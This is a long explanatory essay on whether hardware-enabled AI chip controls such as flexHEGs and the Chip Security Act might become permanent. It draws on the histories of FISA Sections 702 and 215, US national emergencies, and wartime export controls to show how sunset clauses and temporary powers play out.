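# Would AI chip controls become permanent? How emergency and temporary powers persist, and how a chip control could be ended

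## What updatable chip controls are, and what it would mean to end one

An updatable chip control is a mechanism in an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that checks or restricts how the owner uses the chip, under rules that outside parties can change after the sale. A government could use one to enforce its own laws, or to check that another country is keeping to a treaty. The most comprehensive design so far is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described in three linked 2025 reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Nobody has yet built a complete one.

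*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a practical problem with AI agreements that the proposal addresses. A regulator can ask cloud companies in its own country what their customers are doing, but rival countries may have no inspector they would all allow to look that closely. AI chips, or accelerators, offer another place to check, because developers of the largest models need many of them and the supply chain is highly concentrated.

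Whether governments would ever give up such a control, once they had installed it in most large data centres, depends partly on how it works and partly on what counts as giving it up.

### The guarantee processor and the secure enclosure

One of a flexHEG's two main parts is the guarantee processor, a small computer inside or next to the accelerator that monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against the current rules. One possible rule caps the arithmetic operations that go into a single AI model. Developers spread a training run over thousands of chips, so a single chip cannot check this cap alone. Petrie and Aarne therefore sketch a shared count. Each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work has fed into its own chip's work, and sends the log along with any data it passes on.

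The separate entries prevent double counting. For example, chip A might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A single running total on chip A would reach 5,000 because it would count chip A's 2,000 operations twice. With one entry per chip, the log shows 2,000 and 1,000, which add up to the correct 3,000.

What a guarantee processor can do depends on where it is installed. A plug-in device that only measures electric power can observe the accelerator but cannot control it. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. From there, the guarantee processor can both monitor the flow and cut it off. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part for outside engineers to modify.

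The secure enclosure is meant to stop the owner from bypassing these controls with physical tools. It might surround one chip, a rack or, at the extreme, a whole data centre. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure also permanently disables the accelerator, for instance by discharging capacitors into the chip at a voltage that ruins it. Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they find the cost per chip hard to estimate.

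### Who can change the rules

Consumer devices typically install new firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) only if the manufacturer has signed it cryptographically. The flexHEG design would replace that one signature with several. A set of n named approvers, such as states, hold signing keys, and a change takes effect only if at least k of them sign it. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure in pseudocode. With five approvers, A to E, and k set at 3, it runs as follows:

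1. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the proposed firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It goes through the attached signatures one by one. It skips any signature from a party that is not on its stored list of approvers, and any further signature from a party it has already counted.
3. It checks each remaining signature against the fingerprint, using the public key it holds for that party. If the two match, the party counts.
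4. When the count reaches three, it accepts the update. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update and the old rules stay.

Suppose a file arrives with six signatures: two from A, one each from B, C and D, and one from an outsider, F. The chip counts A only once, ignores F, and rejects C's signature because C signed an earlier draft by mistake. That leaves three valid signatures, from A, B and D, so the chip accepts the new rules even though E never signed.

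Petrie and Aarne want several approvers so that no single actor can impose excessive restrictions. But the procedure makes no distinction between an update that tightens the rules and one that loosens them, so the threshold protects existing restrictions too. In general, n − k + 1 parties can block any change by withholding their signatures. With k at 3 that takes three of the five; with k at 4, two; and if all five must sign, any one government can keep the control in place against the wishes of the rest. (The arithmetic is different for rules that carry an end date.)

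An update can also change how the chip accepts later updates, by setting a new list of approvers, a new value of k or a different procedure. In the example, A, B and D could pass an update that removes C and E from the list, and then make all later decisions themselves. They could instead raise k to five, which would give every member a veto over ending the control. An update that emptied the list would freeze whatever rules were then in force, because no later signature would count. The designers could make such changes harder, since Petrie and Aarne allow for different thresholds for different kinds of update. For example, replacing the whole system could require a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a fixed range could require a smaller majority.

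A promise about the future, such as a commitment that the approvers will one day give up control, is harder to build in. Petrie and Aarne note that permanently ruling out certain updates would require a part of the guarantee logic that no update can alter. Such a part would reduce the flexibility the design is meant to provide. If someone later found a security flaw in it, the approvers could not repair it without the chip owners' cooperation.

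### Verification and enforcement

The same hardware can serve for verification, where the chip reports, or for enforcement, where the chip refuses.

In a verification scheme, the guarantee processor issues a signed certificate that a piece of work kept to the rules, and the owner decides whether to show it to anyone. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for this. Updates can be voluntary because each certificate states which set of rules it covers. An operator who stays with the old rules just cannot prove compliance with the new ones. Any penalty has to come from people, such as a regulator or a treaty partner.

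Enforcement also requires that the guarantee processor can stop the accelerator, that the enclosure disables the accelerator if someone breaks in, and that operators cannot ignore updates. For the last requirement, Petrie and Aarne suggest operating licences, which are signed permissions that expire. Without a current licence, the chip stops working.

If governments abandoned a verification scheme but left the hardware in place, a later government could find out what a chip had done by compelling its owner to hand over the certificates. An abandoned enforcement scheme would leave behind a way to switch chips off, which is clearly more serious. But the two kinds of scheme can overlap. Petrie and Aarne describe a combination in which a chip receives its next licence only after auditors have received evidence that it kept to the rules, which turns verification into enforcement. An interlock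 that had only reported for ten years would still sit on the path it would need to block, so what a scheme leaves behind depends on what the installed hardware can do, however it was last used.

### Authority, capability and use

Ending a chip control can mean ending the legal authority to operate it, the technical ability to operate it, or its actual use, and these need not end at the same time.

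Suppose that one of the five governments, country A, repeals the law under which it signed updates. A no longer has legal authority to sign, but the guarantee processors are still in the chips, and the other four governments still hold keys, three of which are enough to sign an update. A's own key also keeps working until someone destroys it or an update removes A from the list, because a chip can check a signature but not whether the signer still had the right to sign.

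A control can fall out of use while the law and the hardware both remain, as when an agency stops asking for certificates or the approvers settle on rules so lax that no ordinary work breaks them. The capability can also end first, for example if someone published a cheap way to defeat the enclosure. The law would then remain, but regulators would have little means of enforcing it through the chips.

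A capability is dormant if it remains in place when nobody has legal authority to use it. A control is retired only if no later decision can switch it on again in the same chip. An update that lifts every restriction therefore doesn't retire the control. It ends the use, and may follow from an end to the authority, but another file with three signatures would bring the restrictions back.

### What exists in December 2026

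Most of these controls are still only proposals. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Samar Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, reviews 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates the feasibility of each as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings are based on published literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so they could understate work that companies or governments keep private. The table compares some of the mechanisms with what is known to exist.

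| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable | In force |
| Cloud companies denying access to customers | Currently deployable | In wide use |
| Location tracking by software | Near-term | Nvidia is making it a condition for some foreign customers |
| Remote attestation (a chip's signed statement about its own state) | Near-term in commercial form; needs research to withstand hostile states | Commercial version on Nvidia's H100 chip |
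| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Counters exist for other purposes; no tamper-resistant version |
| flexHEG certificates | Needs research | Design, plus a prototype that measures power |
| Off-switches in the hardware | Needs research | Design only |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

Joint approval of training runs is the entry in the taxonomy closest to the k-of-n procedure. Ansari lists basic unsettled questions about joint approval, including who manages the keys and what happens when a signatory does not respond. The answers to both would directly affect whether a control could end.

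Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks out of reach. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a mechanism for counting operations on the chip, and that it would take four more years before enough chips carried it. On those figures, a programme that began now would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about adding parts to existing chips, which they think could take two to four years if integration is straightforward.

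### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to enacting a simpler control. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version of that bill contained the Act by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

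Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people as saying that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to the Act's inclusion in the final package. At that point the Act was likely to become law, but negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the package.

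Huizenga's amendment to the House defence bill, offered on 28 June (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre AI chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow a reliable check on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. Periodic on-site audits, attestations by a reliable company, or software that locates the chip by exchanging signals with a trusted server would all qualify, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. The Secretary could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States.

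This is a modest form of verification. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the committee's version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), projects ten extra staff and $12 million in spending through 2031. Nothing in the June wording directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware for location checks, but that clause does not ban the Secretary from requiring them. Another provision lets the Secretary demand "enhanced" mechanisms after further study.

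The June text sets no expiry date for the tracking requirement. The Secretary must study possible improvements within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years, but the requirement continues after that duty ends. The Secretary can waive the requirement only on finding that it unduly burdens American competitiveness, conflicts with national security, and leaves a problem with foreign chips that other export powers have failed to solve. Congress must receive 30 days' notice, with a quantitative analysis. Such a waiver suspends the use of the power but does not repeal the authority. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little in the negotiations, which makes a late expiry clause improbable, though only the released text can confirm this.

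If the Act passes in this form, it will create an open-ended legal authority over a capability that is fairly easy to remove. Audits can be stopped, and an owner or manufacturer can in principle delete tracking software. Some of that capability is arriving before the law. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, although an industry group it belongs to had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Repealing the Act later would not by itself end a condition that Nvidia sets for its own customers.

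### Why permanence is a worry

A flexHEG would be much harder to remove than an audit because it is a physical part. Petrie and Aarne wanted early deployment because companies are building huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 may still run on the same machines. If flexHEGs were deployed early enough to be built into those machines, they would stay in them for as long as the machines ran.

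The approvers could also revive a dormant flexHEG from a distance. They would need only their keys and a new file, which can reach the chips by any channel, even where a data centre has no internet connection. By contrast, a government that has disbanded an inspectorate needs money, staff and time to rebuild it, and a legislature may refuse them. This applies fully only to enforcement. Under a pure verification scheme an operator could decline the file, and under a licence scheme it could refuse the file only until the current licence expired.

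The controls could also be broad in scope. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) envisage an international body that oversees production and keeps a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies look for violations. They would limit this to the most powerful AI chips and accept that small amounts of computing would escape it. But the leading AI developers depend on those chips, so whoever controlled the mechanism would have power over all of them.

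Ansari considers the objection to remote disablement mainly political, because disablement gives the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, leverage that importing states will resist. He also reports fears that established AI firms could capture the system to keep out competitors, or that authoritarian governments could abuse it. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc design the guarantee processor for another's chips, because deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism might allow the first bloc to restrict the second in unexpected ways. The k-of-n procedure is a partial defence, since it stops any group smaller than k from imposing new rules but does not stop a group of k or more from agreeing to keep the power it has.

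## How laws with expiry dates come to be renewed

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The June wording of the Chip Security Act has no such clause for its tracking requirement, but lawmakers who wanted to promise that a chip control was temporary would probably try one first. Without a majority to repeal or renew it, an ordinary law stays in force, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires.

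Some of the best-known temporary powers have lasted for decades, even though an expiry date should make them easy to end. American surveillance law shows in detail how this happens, because Congress has put expiry dates on several powers that intelligence agencies value and civil liberties groups oppose. It also includes two recent cases in which renewal failed.

### How Congress kept renewing Section 702

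In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. This 180-day stopgap expired in February 2008. Five months later Congress replaced it with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 also had an expiry date, and so has every renewal since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

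Under Section 702, a special court approves the government's general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies choose the targets themselves. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Targets must be foreigners abroad, but the agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with them, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search those messages without a warrant. Most of the argument about renewal concerns these searches.

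Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. As an expiry date approaches, officials and their allies warn of a dangerous gap. Before the 2024 renewal, the House Intelligence Committee majority's working group described Section 702 in *FISA Reauthorization* (2023) as one of the most effective tools the agencies had. In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA wrote to congressional leaders that any delay in restoring it would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in Banner and Backbone, a newsletter that summarises other outlets' reporting.

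Outsiders can rarely check such warnings. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence for the president, relies on information collected under Section 702. If so, the agencies use the power heavily. But the figure doesn't show how much of that information they could have obtained with individual court orders, which a legislator would also need to know.

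If the expiry date arrives before lawmakers agree on terms, their leaders usually offer a short extension, often inside a bill that Congress needs to pass. At the end of 2023 they used the annual defence authorisation act to extend Section 702 to 19 April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024). Members vote on the final, negotiated text as a whole, so anyone who wanted a warrant requirement had to accept the extension without one or vote against the entire defence bill.

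Legislators who vote against renewal also risk blame. If an attack follows, opponents can point to the vote and the victims, even if nobody can show that the lapsed power would have prevented the attack. The harm from renewal is spread over many people, most of whom will never learn that an agent read their messages. A cautious politician might therefore vote to renew a power they privately doubt is worth having. This explains why the warnings focus on lives at risk. However, it also implies that renewal should always succeed, and it failed in June 2026.

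### The votes of 2026

The 2024 renewal ran for only two years, to 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes, and CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke with House Republicans to win support. But some 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking a long renewal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026). The House then agreed to a ten-day extension shortly after 2 a.m.

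Speaker Mike Johnson got a three-year renewal through the House on 29 April by attaching an unrelated measure that appealed to Republican holdouts, a ban on a central bank digital currency. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had repeatedly ruled out the ban. On 30 April, both chambers instead passed a second stopgap, which ran to 12 June (AP, 2026).

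Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the power while Pulte was set to hold the post. Seven Republicans joined Democrats in the Senate vote of 5 June (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026), and 19 Republicans voted against a final three-week extension in the House (Guldogan, *US House rejects short-term extension of surveillance law*, 2026).

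| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 April | House | Five years, then 18 months | Both failed |
| 17 April | House and Senate | To 30 April | Passed by voice vote in each chamber |
| 29 April | House | Three years, with the currency ban | Passed, 235–191 |
| 30 April | House and Senate | To 12 June | Passed, 261–111 in the House and unanimously in the Senate |
| 5 June | Senate | Take up the House's three-year bill | Failed, 47–52 |
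| 11 June | House | Three more weeks | Failed, 198–218 |

House leaders brought up the last proposal under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, but it received less than half the votes. In 2024, 147 House Democrats had voted for renewal, according to a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. On 29 April 2026, 42 did, and on 11 June, seven did. The bills differed, but the June bill proposed far less than the April one, so Pulte's appointment probably accounts for much of the drop from April to June.

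The quarrel over Pulte also let each party blame the other for any attack, which presumably weakened the usual pressure on individual members. Johnson accused Democrats of using the law as a political hostage, and Democrats answered that Trump could end the deadlock by reversing the appointment.

### What continued after the lapse

The surveillance continued after 12 June because a transition rule in the 2008 law keeps any order or directive already in force until its own expiry date. The court reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March 2026, and the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue under it until 17 March 2027.

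Companies therefore still have to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that they keep their protection from lawsuits and that the court can hold a company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. The court had already concluded in 2008, after the Protect America Act expired, that it could still enforce directives issued before the expiry.

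So the lapse ended the authority to start a new yearly programme, but the existing one continued. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, though he wanted a prompt renewal in case companies stopped complying. The nine months of continued collection also made it much safer for members to vote no in June.

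When the remaining orders expire, the government will generally have to seek a court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. But a sunset clause ends only the power it applies to, and a government may claim to have others. On 6 June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the George W. Bush administration ran surveillance outside FISA that came to light in 2005.

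Supporters of Section 702 would prefer Congress to restore it before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Himes and his Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, both want a renewal this year (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Warner thinks it could pass only as part of a larger bill. A coalition of 27 groups has urged leaders to keep it out of must-pass legislation (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). On 18 November it was still undecided whether the defence bill would include the renewal, and negotiators were still working on that bill in early December.

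Some supporters say waiting is risky because officials might not have time to obtain new court orders before March. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replies that filing an application would extend the existing orders until the court ruled. If she is right, the hurry is more about which Congress writes the terms than about avoiding a gap in collection.

### How Section 215 expired with majorities in favour of it

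The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept expiry dates for Section 215, which let agencies demand "any tangible thing", such as business records, and for roving wiretaps, which follow a target from one phone to another. A third temporary power, the "lone wolf" provision of 2004, allowed surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect without evidence tying the suspect to a foreign group.

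In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency had been using Section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) reports that the three powers lapsed for a day when they next came up for renewal, in 2015. Congress then restored them with new limits. In November 2019 it extended them again, moving the expiry date from 15 December 2019 to 15 March 2020 (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law).

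On 11 March 2020 the House voted 278 to 136 to renew the powers until December 2023, with modest reforms. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Senate majority leader Mitch McConnell knew that the Senate would not take up the House bill without debating amendments, so he offered a 77-day extension with no reforms. The Senate passed it without debate, but the House had left Washington without acting on it. By then the powers had expired. The Congressional Record's *USA FREEDOM Reauthorization Act of 2020* (2020) quotes McConnell warning colleagues on 16 March that tools used "to keep Americans safe" had lapsed the night before.

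The Senate passed an amended version of the House bill in May by 80 votes to 16 and sent it back to the House (Holland & Knight, 2020). Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders called off the vote. A year later the provisions were still expired.

Both chambers had voted by wide margins to keep these powers, but the powers expired because the chambers never passed the same text. Without a sunset clause, the same disagreement would have left Section 215 in force. So if legislators disagree on the terms, a sunset clause can end a power that most of them want to keep.

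Part of Section 215 survived even so. The Justice Department told two senators in a letter that its wording had reverted to that of 25 October 2001, the day before the PATRIOT Act became law, so agencies kept an older and narrower power to obtain records. An exception also covered earlier investigations. After the 2015 lapse, PBS, citing the New York Times, reported that a similar exception let agencies keep using the powers indefinitely in any investigation that had already begun.

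Section 702's transition rule ends when the last court order expires, but Section 215's exception has no fixed end date. Similarly, if a chip control law expired only for chips sold after a certain date, the chips already in data centres could remain controlled for as long as they ran.

### Renewal by the president alone

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency and use powers that other statutes reserve for emergencies, including the power behind most American economic sanctions. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days to continue it. Congress does not need to vote on the renewal, so the annual expiry date almost never forces it to make a decision.

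The oldest emergency still in force is the one President Carter declared on 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Every president since has continued it. Several dozen are now in force, most of them supporting sanctions, and the yearly notices that renew them are largely routine.

Congress can end an emergency early by a joint resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two-thirds required. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but Congress ignored this for decades. A resolution succeeds if the president signs it, as President Biden did in April 2023 to end the COVID-19 emergency.

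### Which features of the clause change the outcome

Whether a temporary power is renewed appears to depend most on who must act to renew it. Section 215 expired because the House, the Senate and the president all had to agree on one text. The Iran emergency has continued because the president can renew it alone. A chip law could set an expiry date but let the Secretary of Commerce renew tracking each year by notice. The department running the programme would then also decide whether to continue it, and would have little reason to let it expire.

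The length of the term also matters, because it determines how often opponents get a chance to challenge the law and who is in office when they do. The House's 2024 bill would originally have renewed Section 702 for five years, but leaders cut that to two to win over Republicans. With the longer term, Congress would have had no deadline in the year that Trump appointed Pulte. But very short extensions can pass with hardly any scrutiny, because leaders can present them as a little more time for debate. This happened with the ten-day extension of April 2026 and the Senate's 77-day extension of 2020.

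Expiry dates also give both supporters and opponents of a power a chance to change it. Congress has amended Section 702 mainly when renewing it, and the amendments have both limited and expanded the power. The 2024 renewal banned "abouts" collection, in which agencies gather messages that merely mention a target, and added checks on FBI searches. It also let the government seek intelligence on drug trafficking and require help from any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with a few exceptions such as restaurants and dwellings. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the provision on service providers covered "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

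The limits may have had some effect. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Much of the decline could have come from internal rules that predated the 2024 law. The count may also be too low. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, cites press reports of a secret court ruling that criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search.

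That ruling shows why a mandatory review can fail. Because it was classified, members voting on a renewal could not debate the most relevant evidence in public. Cotton and Warner asked the administration in April 2026 to declassify the ruling within 15 days, but it had apparently not appeared by 22 June. Banner and Backbone, relaying Baratta's reporting, adds that officials missed a legal deadline of 13 September and had sent Congress four compliance reports without declassifying any. A chip control could have the same problem, especially if intelligence agencies searched for violations, as Aarne and Petrie envisage.

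### Laws that did expire, and the problem with famous examples

Some temporary laws end on time. In 1798 the Federalist majority in Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious writing against the government. It was set to expire on 3 March 1801, the last day of President John Adams's term. After the Federalists lost the election of 1800, the House rejected an attempt to continue the Act, and it expired the day before Thomas Jefferson, who opposed it, took office. A majority that expects to hand a power to its opponents has a reason to let it expire, but it may instead hurry to renew the power on its own terms first, as some supporters of Section 702 are now trying to do.

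The United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act, passed in March 2020, set a two-year limit on most of its emergency provisions and gave the House of Commons a vote every six months on whether to keep them. The Commons never voted them down, approving them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. Ministers nevertheless ended some provisions early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. But the lockdown rules in England rested mainly on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date and remained available for the next epidemic.

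These cases cannot show how often legislatures renew temporary laws in general. Section 702 is famous largely because Congress kept renewing it, and hardly anyone writes about a temporary law that lapsed unopposed. Suppose a legislature passes 100 temporary laws and renews 16 of the 20 that grant controversial powers and 20 of the 80 minor ones. It has renewed 36 per cent of them, but someone who studied only the controversial laws would put the rate at 80 per cent. The same problem may affect the wartime examples behind the ratchet effect, the thesis that government power never fully shrinks back after a crisis.

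A better estimate would start from a complete list of temporary laws passed in some period and follow each one to its end. Even then, the overall rate might be a poor guide to chip controls. In the invented example, an AI chip control would belong with the 20 controversial powers, because an agency would rely on it and there would be a security argument for keeping it, so the 80 per cent figure would be more relevant.

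The PATRIOT Act and the lone wolf provision together created 17 temporary surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of them (82 per cent) permanent in a single law, so those 14 are closer to one decision than to 14. The other three expired in 2020 after years of extensions. A count of only the powers that still had expiry dates in 2020 would leave out the 14 and show every power expiring.

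## How wartime controls outlived their wars, and which did not

Governments gain many temporary powers at once in wartime, usually promising to give them up when the fighting ends. Two well-known theories hold that governments keep part of what they gain. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman proposed the displacement effect in 1961, and the economic historian Robert Higgs set out the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Both theories are about the growth of government as a whole, so neither predicts whether a particular control will last. The histories of individual wartime controls are better evidence of that, and governments did dismantle some of those controls.

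### The displacement effect and the ratchet effect

In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) tried to explain why British public spending had grown so much since 1890. They argued that voters' ideas of a tolerable tax burden hold spending down in peacetime, but that in wartime voters accept higher rates and new taxes, many of which remain afterwards. As Perlego's *Public Expenditure* explains their theory, the state ends the war with more revenue than before and spends it on social needs that it had not previously met.

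Higgs focuses more on the government's powers than on its spending. In a crisis, the public demands action, and officials often prefer giving orders to raising taxes because orders hide the cost. Conscription, for example, lets an army pay soldiers less than it would need to offer volunteers, and the difference never appears in a budget. Much of this apparatus disappears when the crisis ends. But according to Econlib's *Government Growth*, some of the new powers survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and they help government grow in peacetime. Higgs also argues that people come to see a larger government as normal.

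Peacock and Wiseman's evidence is a long series of spending figures, which jump during the world wars and then stay above their prewar level. Higgs relies more on detailed histories of the two world wars and the Great Depression, and he distrusts spending as a measure. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of his book, quotes him as saying that the size of government rarely matches its essence, "which is coercive power". He may be right, but this makes his theory harder to test, because nobody has a good way to add up coercive power.

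A before-and-after comparison can also make ordinary growth look like a ratchet. Suppose public spending is rising by half a percentage point of national income each year. It stands at 20 per cent when a war begins, peaks at 50 per cent, and is 26 per cent ten years after the war began. The old trend alone would have taken spending to 25 per cent by then, so the war accounts for at most one point of the six-point rise.

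The evidence from other countries is mixed. Perlego, citing a 1969 study by the economist Richard Musgrave, reports that the displacement effect was brief in Britain and West Germany after the world wars, and weaker in the United States. Sweden stayed out of both wars and still built one of the world's largest public sectors, so war isn't necessary for such growth. According to the wiki article *Crisis and Leviathan*, the reviewer Gary Anderson accepted that crises drive government growth but thought Higgs limited longer comparisons by starting in 1900.

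Even if the displacement effect were well confirmed, we could infer little from it about chip controls, because a control can be powerful and cost little. The projected cost of the Chip Security Act, for example, would be too small to notice in national spending figures.

### American export controls since 1940

The American system of export controls, which now covers AI chips, began as a wartime measure. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces it to July 1940, when Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment and munitions. In 1942, with the United States at war, Congress extended the power to civilian goods.

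In the Second Decontrol Act of 1947, Congress declared a general policy of eliminating emergency wartime controls, but it also extended the president's power over exports, with an expiry date. Congress now wanted the power in order to limit price rises at home. The war had wrecked farms and factories in Europe and East Asia, and Congress feared that foreign demand for American goods would push up domestic prices.

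Relations with the Soviet Union soon became another reason for the controls. The Export Control Act of 1949 let the government control exports to protect the domestic economy, support foreign policy and safeguard national security. The act was due to expire in 1951, but the Korean War had begun by then, and Congress kept renewing it with few changes for almost 20 years.

The government kept the power to control exports throughout, but came to use it less strictly. By the late 1960s American firms were complaining that they were losing sales to European and Japanese competitors, whose governments had looser rules. Congress replaced the 1949 law with the less restrictive Export Administration Act of 1969, and loosened the rules again in 1977 and 1979.

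From the 1970s Congress often failed to renew the law in time. When the 1969 Act lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Later presidents used its peacetime replacement, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president regulate foreign economic transactions after declaring a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act let them extend the emergency each year by issuing a notice. Fergusson and colleagues calculate that IEEPA was the legal basis for the controls for nearly 24 years from 1994, apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001 when Congress revived the 1979 Act.

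The Export Administration Act expired as its sunset clause required, but the controls continued under emergency powers. President George W. Bush's order of August 2001 cited the Act's expiry as part of the reason for declaring an emergency. Exporters would have noticed little difference, because the same department kept issuing licences under the same regulations.

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. It repealed most of the 1979 Act and gave the controls a permanent legal basis, according to Hogan Lovells' *Congress mandates permanent statutory basis for U.S. export control regime* (2018). Unlike the laws before it, it has no expiry date.

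| Period | Main legal basis | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1945 | Wartime laws of 1940 and 1942 | Supplying the war effort |
| 1945–1949 | Extensions with expiry dates | Limiting shortages and inflation at home |
| 1949–1969 | Export Control Act | Containing the Soviet bloc |
| 1969–1994 | Export Administration Acts, with emergency orders in the gaps | The same, with more concern for American trade |
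| 1994–2018 | Emergency orders, except for ten months | Limiting the spread of weapons and sensitive technology |
| Since 2018 | Export Control Reform Act | Mainly competition with China |

Today's chip export rules are part of this system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations under the 2018 Act, as the Congressional Research Service explains. In October 2022, the bureau used them to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

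Section 215 expired when Congress failed to renew it, but export controls survived similar lapses because the president could continue them under another law. A sunset clause alone might therefore not end a chip control. The law would also have to bar the president from reimposing the control under emergency powers. The risk of reimposition is greatest for exported chips, because IEEPA covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It would be a much weaker basis for controlling chips that American companies own and use at home.

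### Two more wartime laws with peacetime uses

The law that Ford used in 1976 had also outlasted the war it was written for. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to stop commerce with Germany and its allies. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close the country's banks during a financial panic, and within days Congress amended it to cover peacetime emergencies. Later presidents used it in ways far from its original purpose, including to limit American investment abroad.

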